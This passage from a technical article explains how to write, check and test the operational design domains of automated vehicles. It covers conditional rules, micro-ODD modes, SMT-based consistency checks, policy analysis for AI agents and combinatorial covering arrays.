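The rear vehicle responds after a delay ρ, during which it might still be accelerating at a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front vehicle brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms are the distance the rear vehicle needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping.

The table gives some of their results in metres, for a speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), a delay of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.3 g. One g is 9.8 m/s².

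| Braking of the vehicle ahead | Rear vehicle brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | At 0.3–0.4 g | At 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 g | 621.0 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 674.1 | 78.8 | 19.3 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| Over 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

The largest gap, 727 m, applies when the rear vehicle is on ice and the vehicle ahead can stop almost at once. A definition with one limit for all conditions would have to require 727 m everywhere, including on dry roads, where 40.5 m would normally be enough. At 90 km/h, 727 m is 29 seconds of driving, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

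### A few named modes

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", which are in effect named modes with their own limits. A vehicle might have one mode for flat, dry roads and another for icy hills, and switch between them as conditions change. Each mode's limits can then be a plain list, based on the worst conditions in that mode only.

The modes are still parts of a single ODD. ASAM insists that one automated feature has one ODD, which may include both day and night.

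The number of modes can also grow quickly. The full version of the gap table has 42 cells, and dividing both vehicles' speeds into ten bands each would raise that to 4,200. Koopman and colleagues avoid this by using narrow modes for common situations and broad, cautious ones for rare situations. A dry divided highway at 54 to 56 mph might have its own mode, while one slow mode could cover every icy hill. They would add a mode only if it allowed noticeably smaller gaps in a common situation and the vehicle could reliably tell when it applied.

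A manufacturer can also add modes over time. It might start with a cautious mode that keeps the vehicle below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then add faster modes as it tests them. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, likewise divide the ODD into micro-ODDs so that developers can validate it in manageable sections.

The main drawback is that the vehicle has to choose the right mode. A proof that 40.5 m is a safe gap on a dry road doesn't apply if the vehicle is on ice. Koopman and colleagues accept this and treat the choice as a question of probability, separate from the proof for each mode. For example, if the temperature is near freezing and it has rained recently, the vehicle would switch to a mode that allows for ice even if it hadn't detected any.

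Suppose that the shuttle may not drive in rain at night and may use only lit streets at night. Both rules apply only at night, so dividing the domain into a day mode and a night mode works well.

| Mode | Weather | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry or rain | Lit or unlit |
| Night | Dry | Lit |

Each row is a plain list, and together the rows describe the domain exactly. Eight more bans involving night would lengthen the second row without adding a third row. A ban on roadworks in heavy traffic, however, would split both modes in two. The developers could instead keep two modes and write that ban separately.

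The shuttle also needs a plan for changing modes. Night mode does not allow driving in rain, so if it is raining at dusk, the shuttle has to finish its trip before dark. The operator knows when sunset is and can plan for this. If rain begins during a night trip, the shuttle has to perform its fallback manoeuvre.

### Exceptions and hierarchies

A general rule with exceptions is often the shortest way to write a large domain. "All roads except motorways" takes one line, however many other types of road there are. Connected Places Catapult considers such expressions necessary because all but the simplest definitions would otherwise have to name every item.

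However, the general part can include things its author never considered. If a new edition of the taxonomy adds a type of road, "all roads except motorways" will allow it. A list of named road types would exclude it, which is safer on the road, but engineers might then never test the vehicle on that type of road even if it meets one. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends that each definition name the exact version of the taxonomy it uses, and that a migration tool show users any change in meaning.

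Exceptions are also harder to read when they have exceptions of their own. In the restriction about pedestrians and cyclists, a reader has to work through "cannot" and "unless" to find out whether a lit street is allowed.

Hierarchies shorten definitions by grouping attributes or their values. In Connected Places Catapult's example, the single entry "Arterial (all)" replaces seven types of road. But a strict hierarchy allows only one way of grouping. If it first divides roads into urban and rural, a developer can't refer to all dual carriageways at once, because some are in each group. Animals are harder to group, because a dog could be classed as small, medium, domestic or common on British roads. Allowing groups to overlap solves this, but it creates many more groups to maintain, and readers can't be sure what a group contains without looking it up.

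A hierarchy can also help engineers search for interactions. OpenODC sorts the 144 Chinese elements into seven categories, which form only 21 pairs of categories. If weather and driver condition clearly don't interact, engineers can skip every pair that combines an element from one with an element from the other. If the categories were equal in size, each such decision would rule out about 420 pairs of elements, so engineers could miss a dangerous combination if they decided carelessly.

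A hierarchy still needs rules that connect its branches. Most taxonomies put rain and darkness in different branches, for example, so a rule about driving in rain at night has to connect the two. Engineers often arrange possible test inputs in a tree, but Wiesbrock argues that an ODD needs more general structures that can also represent logical relations.

### Replacing several attributes with one

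Many rules about rain, fog, darkness and speed exist because the vehicle must be able to stop within the distance it can see. A developer can state that requirement directly. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists it among the basic safety requirements for normal driving.

This can save a lot of writing. With four levels of rain, three of fog, three of light and two kinds of road surface, a full table of top speeds would have 72 entries. The direct requirement takes one line:

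`stopping_distance <= detection_distance`

It would also cover things the table omits, such as a dirty camera or a worn tyre, as long as the vehicle can measure their effects.

Suppose the shuttle can detect a pedestrian at 30 m on a dry day, 24 m on a rainy day, 21 m on a dry night and 15 m on a rainy night. These figures are invented, and the stopping distances use the same delay and decelerations as before. The route's speed limit is 40 km/h.

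| Conditions | Detection distance | Stopping distance from 40 km/h | Allowed at 40 km/h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 30 m | 13.3 m | Yes |
| Rainy day | 24 m | 17.9 m | Yes |
| Dry night | 21 m | 13.3 m | Yes |
| Rainy night | 15 m | 17.9 m | No |

The single requirement has the same effect as the ban on rain at night, except that it would let the shuttle drive on a rainy night at up to 36 km/h, a speed from which it could stop within 15 m. If the developers distrust the shuttle only because it can't see far enough, the requirement is better than the ban. If they also worry that the software might mistake reflections on wet roads for obstacles, they should keep the ban, because the requirement doesn't address that risk. They would want a safety margin in either case.

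A derived attribute has to specify what the vehicle must detect, because a general visibility figure wouldn't show whether a particular camera can detect a person in dark clothes. Czarnecki gives a sample requirement for detecting pedestrians within 10 m, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, a position accurate to within half a metre and at most one miss in a billion.

The vehicle also has to know the value while it is driving. In winter, for example, the temperature of the road surface matters greatly. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates* estimates this temperature using the vehicle's air-temperature sensor and a model of road weather. The aim is to help vehicles avoid leaving their ODD unnecessarily when a road is cold but safe, though a bad estimate could keep a vehicle driving on ice.

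Passengers can check the forecast for rain and the time of sunset, but they can't look up tonight's detection distance. Connected Places Catapult suggests that an ODD for a Level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that can be predicted before the vehicle commits to entering them. A derived attribute such as detection distance can meet that standard if the operator can estimate it from the forecast.

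### Narrowing the domain during operation

Faults multiply combinations just as weather does. Ten subsystems that can each work or fail give a vehicle 1,024 possible states, and developers can't write a separate domain for each. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* proposes that the vehicle keep a version of its ODD in software and adjust it to what its systems can currently do. Colwell built a proof of concept at the University of Waterloo.

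If a sensor failure shortens the vehicle's detection range, the vehicle can continue in the part of its ODD where the shorter range is enough, and may be able to finish its trip. Colwell and others call this part a "restricted operational domain" in a 2018 paper, which Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

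In Eichenseer and colleagues' simulation, a car with a camera and a lidar needed the lidar at night to meet the regulation's detection range at top speed. With a conditional rule, the car could lower its top speed at night only when the lidar was out of order, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to restrict night driving permanently in case the lidar failed.

If each fault has its own restriction and the vehicle applies the restrictions for all its current faults, developers need ten rules for ten faults instead of 1,024 domains, one for each combination. This works only if the faults don't interact. A vehicle might manage without its radar or without its lidar, but not without both. Applying only the two separate restrictions when both fail would leave a domain that is too large, so developers have to add a rule for that combination, as they did for rain at night.

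In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues apply a similar idea to weakened brakes. The vehicle could lower its top speed or leave a larger gap instead of stopping. Suppose the fault cuts braking on a dry road from 8 to 4 m/s². A vehicle that could stop within 42 m from 80 km/h could then do so from at most about 59 km/h. They want the vehicle to work out such limits in real time, and expect it to stop if it can't find a safe domain. They argue that continuing can be safer than stopping in an emergency lane.

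How much ability a vehicle must keep after a fault depends on what it still has to do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) separates faults after which the vehicle should keep driving in a reduced way from those after which it only needs to reach a safe stop.

The approach depends on the vehicle detecting its own faults. A vehicle that doesn't detect its weakened brakes will keep using the larger domain. Brettin and colleagues choose a more cautious design for remotely driven vehicles. They limit the domain from the start to places where the vehicle could stop safely by itself if the connection failed. This excludes some places the vehicle could serve while the connection works, but the vehicle never has to shrink its domain when the connection fails.

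### The case for plain lists

A plain list is easy to use because a driver can check each line on its own. A driver who sees rain reads the line about rain and can stop there if rain is not allowed. With conditional rules, the answer may also depend on the light, the speed and the type of road, and the driver may have only a few seconds to work it out.

Lists also make comparison easier. According to OpenODC, manufacturers describe their limits in different formats and terms, so drivers have to relearn them when they change brands, and regulators can't compare systems directly. A shared form with one answer per attribute would help, although it would hide any conditional limits.

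Connected Places Catapult warns that a definition becomes harder to understand as its conditions grow in number and complexity, which could be a problem for regulators and for the safety drivers who supervise test vehicles. This warning is a judgement, not an experimental result. The paper still recommends a language that can express conditions, because real systems may need them. ASAM wants to keep the core of its language simple for people who aren't specialists in computer languages.

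Some anecdotal evidence suggests that even specialists get confused. ASAM's faulty fog rule is one example. Connected Places Catapult defines a "restrictive" definition as one that lists what is allowed, but a few paragraphs later it gives "not dirt roads" as an example of restrictive language, which is permissive by its own definition. These mistakes don't show how often ordinary readers would misunderstand a conditional rule, or whether they would do better with a list. Researchers could test this by giving drivers the same domain in both forms and asking them whether they could use the system on a rainy night.

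Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to think that a few conditional rules are harmless. "No service in the rain after dark" fits on one line of a timetable, and most passengers will understand it. Twenty such rules would be harder to follow, but the 1,048,576 lists that might replace them would be no easier to read.

A manufacturer can describe the same domain differently for different readers. OpenODC already offers separate views for developers and consumers. A car could enforce detailed conditional rules while its owner's manual gave a shorter, plain list, as long as everything the list allowed was also inside the enforced domain. The owner would then miss some chances to use the system, but would not rely on it in conditions where it would not operate.

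## How can a conditional definition be checked and tested?

A person who reads 20 conditional rules one at a time can easily miss how they combine. Software can search a definition for contradictions, gaps and unintended changes. Developers also have to test the vehicle or agent itself, because a definition with no logical mistakes can still permit conditions that the system can't handle.

### Five questions about the text

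A definition is in effect a logical formula that is true for exactly the combinations it accepts. Five useful questions about it can each be answered by checking whether a certain kind of combination exists.

| Question | Search for a combination that... | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules contradict one another? | satisfies every rule | If there is none, the system may never run |
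| Is some value never usable? | satisfies every rule and has that value | If there is none, the value is dead |
| Is a rule redundant? | satisfies all the other rules but breaks this one | If there is none, the rule changes nothing |
| What did a revision add? | satisfies the new definition but not the old one | Each one is newly permitted |
| Does an ODD cover a city's conditions? | can occur in the city but lies outside the ODD | Each one is a gap in the service |

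For the shuttle, the last search would find rainy nights, so the operator would know to plan for them. The search for dead values would have exposed the fault in ASAM's fog rule, which accepted no combination with heavy fog.

### Three reasonable rules that rule out the night

Suppose three engineers each add a rule to the shuttle's definition.

1. At night, the shuttle may use only lit streets, because its camera needs the light.
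2. On lit streets, which are the town's main roads, it must cruise at 30 km/h or more so that it doesn't hold up traffic.
3. At night, it must cruise at 20 km/h or less, because it can't see as far.

Let N stand for night, L for a lit street and F for a cruising speed of at least 30 km/h. The rules become:

`N => L`

`L => F`

`N => not F`

At night, the first rule requires a lit street, the second then requires a speed of at least 30 km/h, and the third forbids that speed. The shuttle can therefore never run at night. Any two of the rules would still allow some night service, so an engineer who compared them in pairs would miss the conflict.

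Three of the eight combinations of N, L and F satisfy all the rules, so a tool that checked only for contradictions would approve the definition. But all three are daytime combinations. Someone has to check separately whether any night combination satisfies the rules, and then decide which rule to relax.

A satisfiability (SAT) solver automates this kind of reasoning. It takes a formula with yes-or-no variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. A typical solver tries a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. It also records what caused the contradiction so that it can avoid similar ones.

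A SAT solver treats "20 km/h or less" and "30 km/h or more" as unrelated variables unless engineers add a rule that they exclude each other. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine the same search with arithmetic and methods for other kinds of data, such as text, so engineers can write speeds as numbers.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) uses an SMT solver to check transactions by AI agents that handle cryptocurrency. Prices may move after the check, so the solver searches a range of prices for any that would break the owner's loss limit. If it finds none, the limit holds throughout the range. Otherwise it returns an example, such as a loss of $3,458 when one asset costs 2,487.5 and another 1.005.

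The paper concedes that this policy didn't need a solver, because the worst case is always at a corner of the range and a short program could check the corners. According to the paper, solvers should be more useful when policies link several assets or the assets' prices move together.

### VeriODD

SMT solvers can't read YAML definitions directly, so VeriODD, the tool by Rafie and colleagues, translates them into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, and then runs one called Z3. Each module of the definition becomes a function that returns true or false.

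The user chooses which modules to check, and the tool checks whether any combination satisfies them. If the user adds the vehicle's current situation, the tool instead checks whether the vehicle is inside its domain.

In the parking example, the space is 13 m long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", so the assistant may not park there. If the user selects only the module for supported conditions, the same situation passes, because the ban on snowy shoulders is in another module.

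Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 tests that compare VeriODD's translations with the expected output. The tests can find errors in the translator but not in an ODD. The researchers also ran VeriODD on carmakers' own definitions, which they can't publish.

The paper reports timings for checking between 10 and 5,000 situations against an ODD with six variables and another with 1,000. The total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to check recorded drives. But these timings are little help in predicting how long harder questions would take. A complete situation fixes every variable, so the solver only has to work out whether the formula is true. A search for contradictions leaves the variables open, and the paper gives no separate timings for it.

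If a situation omits an attribute, the generated code seems to let the solver choose its value. The parking assistant could then pass the check on a snowy shoulder because its sensors had failed to identify the location. A vehicle with a missing reading should instead check whether any possible value would put it outside its domain. Letting the solver fill in values is still useful at the design stage, where a developer could look for dead values by entering a situation that contains only "night".

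### Comparing access policies

The analysis of access policies is more mature. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language restricted so that a solver can always settle questions about its policies. To compare two sets of policies, the software builds a formula that is true for any request that one set allows and the other denies. If the solver finds such a request, the software shows it to the developer. Translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

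Amazon Web Services has since released open-source tools for this. Its *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing service that splits one long rule into three shorter ones. The new rules let owners see their photos, let everyone see image files, and forbid access to private files. The tool reports that these rules allow less than the original, although they look equivalent. Because a prohibition overrides every permission, owners can no longer open their own private photos.

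A change that appears to tighten a rule can loosen it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an AI agent that may discount orders of 50 or more items, except for limited-edition products. A revision narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The revised rule is longer, but it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the original did not. A vehicle developer would make the same mistake by expecting a stricter definition after changing "no motorways in rain" to "no motorways in rain at night".

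In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved that five such analyses are correct, provided that the solver is correct. A demonstration tool built on them found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications. The largest had 15 rules, and the tool completed 448 queries about it in seven seconds. The examples are small, but Torlak reports that AWS runs a similar analyser for another policy language a billion times a day.

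### Conflicts between agent rules

Some systems for AI agents define conflict more strictly than Cedar does. In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes new rules in response to an agent's mistakes, and a program accepts only rule sets without conflicts. Two rules conflict if one allows an event that the other refuses.

One of Nguyen and colleagues' rules prohibits sending confidential data to external recipients. If another rule allowed every email to approved suppliers, the two would conflict when someone emailed a confidential file to an approved supplier. Cedar would apply the prohibition. Nguyen and colleagues' system requires somebody to narrow one of the rules, which takes more work, but readers then don't need to know which rule takes precedence.

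Other mistakes are easy to find without a solver. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract rules from customer-service policies. Simple checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. One rule blocked every tool, including the two that check identity, until the customer had proved their identity. Comparing lists of tool names was enough to catch this.

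But these checks examine each rule separately. Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass and still stop the agent, because each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Finding such a conflict requires considering sequences of calls, which *MANTRA* (2026) does with Z3 when it compares an agent's compliance checks with a model of its tools. It searches sequences only up to a fixed length, so it could miss a conflict that needs a longer one.

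### How hard is the search?

Deciding whether any combination satisfies a set of yes-or-no rules is NP-complete. Checking a proposed combination is easy, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other difficult problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

Many practical definitions are much easier than the worst case. If no rule involves more than two yes-or-no conditions, a fast method always works. Any implication can be reversed, so `N => not F` also means `F => not N`. In the shuttle's three rules, this gives a chain:

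`N => L => F => not N`

If the conditions imply that when it is night it is not night, then night is a dead value, meaning that no permitted situation can include it. A program can find every dead value by starting from each value in turn and following the chain of implications. Even if all 144 elements of the Chinese standard were yes-or-no attributes, the program would have only 288 values to start from.

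Rules with three or more conditions can produce cases that are hard to check, though modern solvers handle many formulas with thousands of variables. Numerical rules that use only simple comparisons and sums are usually manageable, but if rules can multiply unknown whole numbers of any size, no algorithm can check every case.

### Consistent but wrong

A definition that permits everything would pass most of these checks, because it has no contradictions, dead values or redundant rules and it covers every city. A solver can find a mistake in such a definition only by comparing it with a separate statement of what the developers want.

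*AutoCedar* builds such a statement from small pieces that a reviewer approves one at a time. It then calculates a "floor", the requests that the policy must allow, and a "ceiling", the only requests that the policy may allow. The shuttle's floor might include rainy days and dry nights, and its ceiling would exclude rainy nights. Policies written this way matched the reference policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote them directly.

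Checks can still miss mistakes in the vocabulary. In one example, members of a band are allowed to download its new album. If the system records only that somebody is a "band member", and not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album, and no later check would find the error.

A policy can also be logically sound but useless. Mondl and colleagues automatically checked their rules for medical records for conflicts and for rules with no effect. The resulting policy would still have blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs that tried to change a record.

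Replaying old records can reveal this kind of problem. Yu and colleagues describe a telephone company's agent that must check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. When they replayed earlier conversations, the rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Vehicle developers could replay recorded drives in the same way.

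*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends mutation testing, among other checks. Developers deliberately alter a rule and see whether any test fails. For the shuttle, they might change "rain and night" to "rain or night". If every test still passed, the tests would be too weak to catch that error.

### Covering every pair in a few tests

All these checks concern the rules. Developers have to drive or simulate the shuttle to find out whether it can handle the conditions the rules permit. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to test by driving.

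A covering array is a much smaller set of tests than the full set of combinations of attribute values. Kokkala, Meagher and Naserasr (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, define it as a table in which, for any t columns, every possible sequence of t values occurs in at least one row. Each column is an attribute and each row is a test. With t = 2, the tests include every pair of values for any two attributes. Four tests are enough for three attributes with two values each.

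| Test | Rain | Night | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Eight tests can cover all pairs of 20 attributes. In the first test, every attribute is "no". Each attribute is then "yes" in a different group of four of the remaining seven tests, and "no" in the other three. There are 35 such groups, enough for 20 attributes.

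This works because any two attributes appear in all four combinations of "yes" and "no". Both are "no" in the first test. The groups of four tests in which each is "yes" must share at least one test, because two separate groups would need eight tests and only seven remain. Both attributes are therefore "yes" in at least one test. The groups are different but equal in size, so each also contains a test that the other lacks, which gives "yes, no" and "no, yes".

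Seven tests would not be enough. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) discusses a theorem, proved in 1973 by Katona and by Kleitman and Spencer, that m tests can cover at most C(m − 1, ⌊m/2⌋ − 1) yes-or-no attributes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Seven tests can therefore cover at most C(6, 2) = 15 attributes, and eight can cover C(7, 3) = 35.

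The number of tests grows slowly with the number of attributes but quickly with the number of values and the size of the groups. For n attributes with v values each, tested in groups of t, it is proportional to vᵗ log n, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testers should therefore divide rainfall or speed into a few bands. The choice of bands matters, because a single test of "heavy rain" at 10 mm/h would miss a problem that begins at 30 mm/h.

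### When some pairs are forbidden

The second test in the table is a rainy night, which the shuttle's definition excludes. The developers can't simply delete it, because it is the only test of rain without roadworks and of night without roadworks. They have to replace it with two tests, a rainy day and a dry night, both without roadworks. Excluding rainy nights removes one pair of values but raises the number of tests from four to five.

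Rules can also combine to exclude a pair of values that no single rule excludes. If night requires a lit street and lit streets require at least 30 km/h, no permitted test can combine night with 20 km/h. A program that creates covering arrays has to detect such pairs, or it will keep searching for a test that can't exist. It can use a solver to check which pairs are possible.

Developers should still test forbidden combinations separately, to confirm that the system refuses to start or stops safely. For the shuttle, that means simulating rain that begins during a night trip. Each test should break only one rule, because if the shuttle refuses to run on a rainy night with roadworks in heavy traffic, developers can't tell whether it detected the rainy night.

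### How many conditions does a fault need?

None of the four tests in the table combines rain, night and roadworks. A system that could handle any two of these conditions but not all three would pass every test. Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough therefore depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real faults.

Kuhn and colleagues collected the data in the table, which shows the percentage of failures that involved no more than the given number of variables. TCAS is an aircraft collision avoidance system, and its errors were planted for the study.

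| System | 1 variable | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Testing every pair would have covered between 53% and 97% of the failures. SBA Research (2019) later presented data on more systems, and again no failure involved more than six variables. Testing larger groups can also be practical. Kuhn and colleagues cover all groups of three among 34 yes-or-no variables with 33 tests, although there are about 17 billion combinations.

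This is good evidence against relying on pairs alone, but weaker evidence that six is a limit. The data include only failures that somebody found, and a failure that needs eight unusual conditions could go undetected for years. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* also states that testing groups of four to six can't guarantee finding every defect.

The systems in the table also differ from a shuttle on a wet road in how consistently they fail. A program usually fails every time it receives the inputs that trigger a fault, so one test can expose the fault, whereas the shuttle's camera may detect a pedestrian on one rainy run and miss the same pedestrian on the next.

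Testers also need to know the correct result of each test. Kuhn and colleagues note that 1,000 sets of test inputs are of little use if nobody can determine the correct output for each. For a vehicle, the requirement that it can stop within the distance it can see could partly define the correct result.

### Measuring coverage of an ODD

Developers often have test records before they have a test plan. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, propose measuring the share of possible pairs or larger groups of conditions that existing tests cover. For example, Jiang and colleagues' camera experiment covered three of the four combinations of weather and light, or 75%, and left out a clear night. For an ODD, the total should include only permitted combinations. Otherwise, measured coverage will fall whenever a developer adds a ban.

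Felske and colleagues propose repeatedly comparing a farm machine's ODD with a set of test scenarios. A scenario outside the ODD may reveal a gap in the definition, or it may be a situation that the machine can't handle and the definition should exclude.

*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe) proposes a way to measure whether the data used to train and test a vision system covers its ODD. The method would check that every scenario appears in the data, that each has enough examples, and that the data as a whole represents the ODD without bias. Rabe plans to apply it to three well-known driving datasets but has not yet reported results.

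The number of examples matters as much as whether each scenario is included. A system that fails 10% of the time passes a single test 90% of the time. If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, it passes n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, developers need 299 runs without a failure.

Repeating each of the eight tests 299 times would take 2,392 runs and still mostly provide evidence about only eight combinations. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, the pair "rain and roadworks" occurs in 262,144 combinations, and the eight tests include at most three of them. Covering arrays are good for finding unexpected interactions with few tests. To estimate a failure rate, developers need many more runs in conditions that vary as they do on the shuttle's route, with extra runs in rare conditions where a failure could kill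 somebody.
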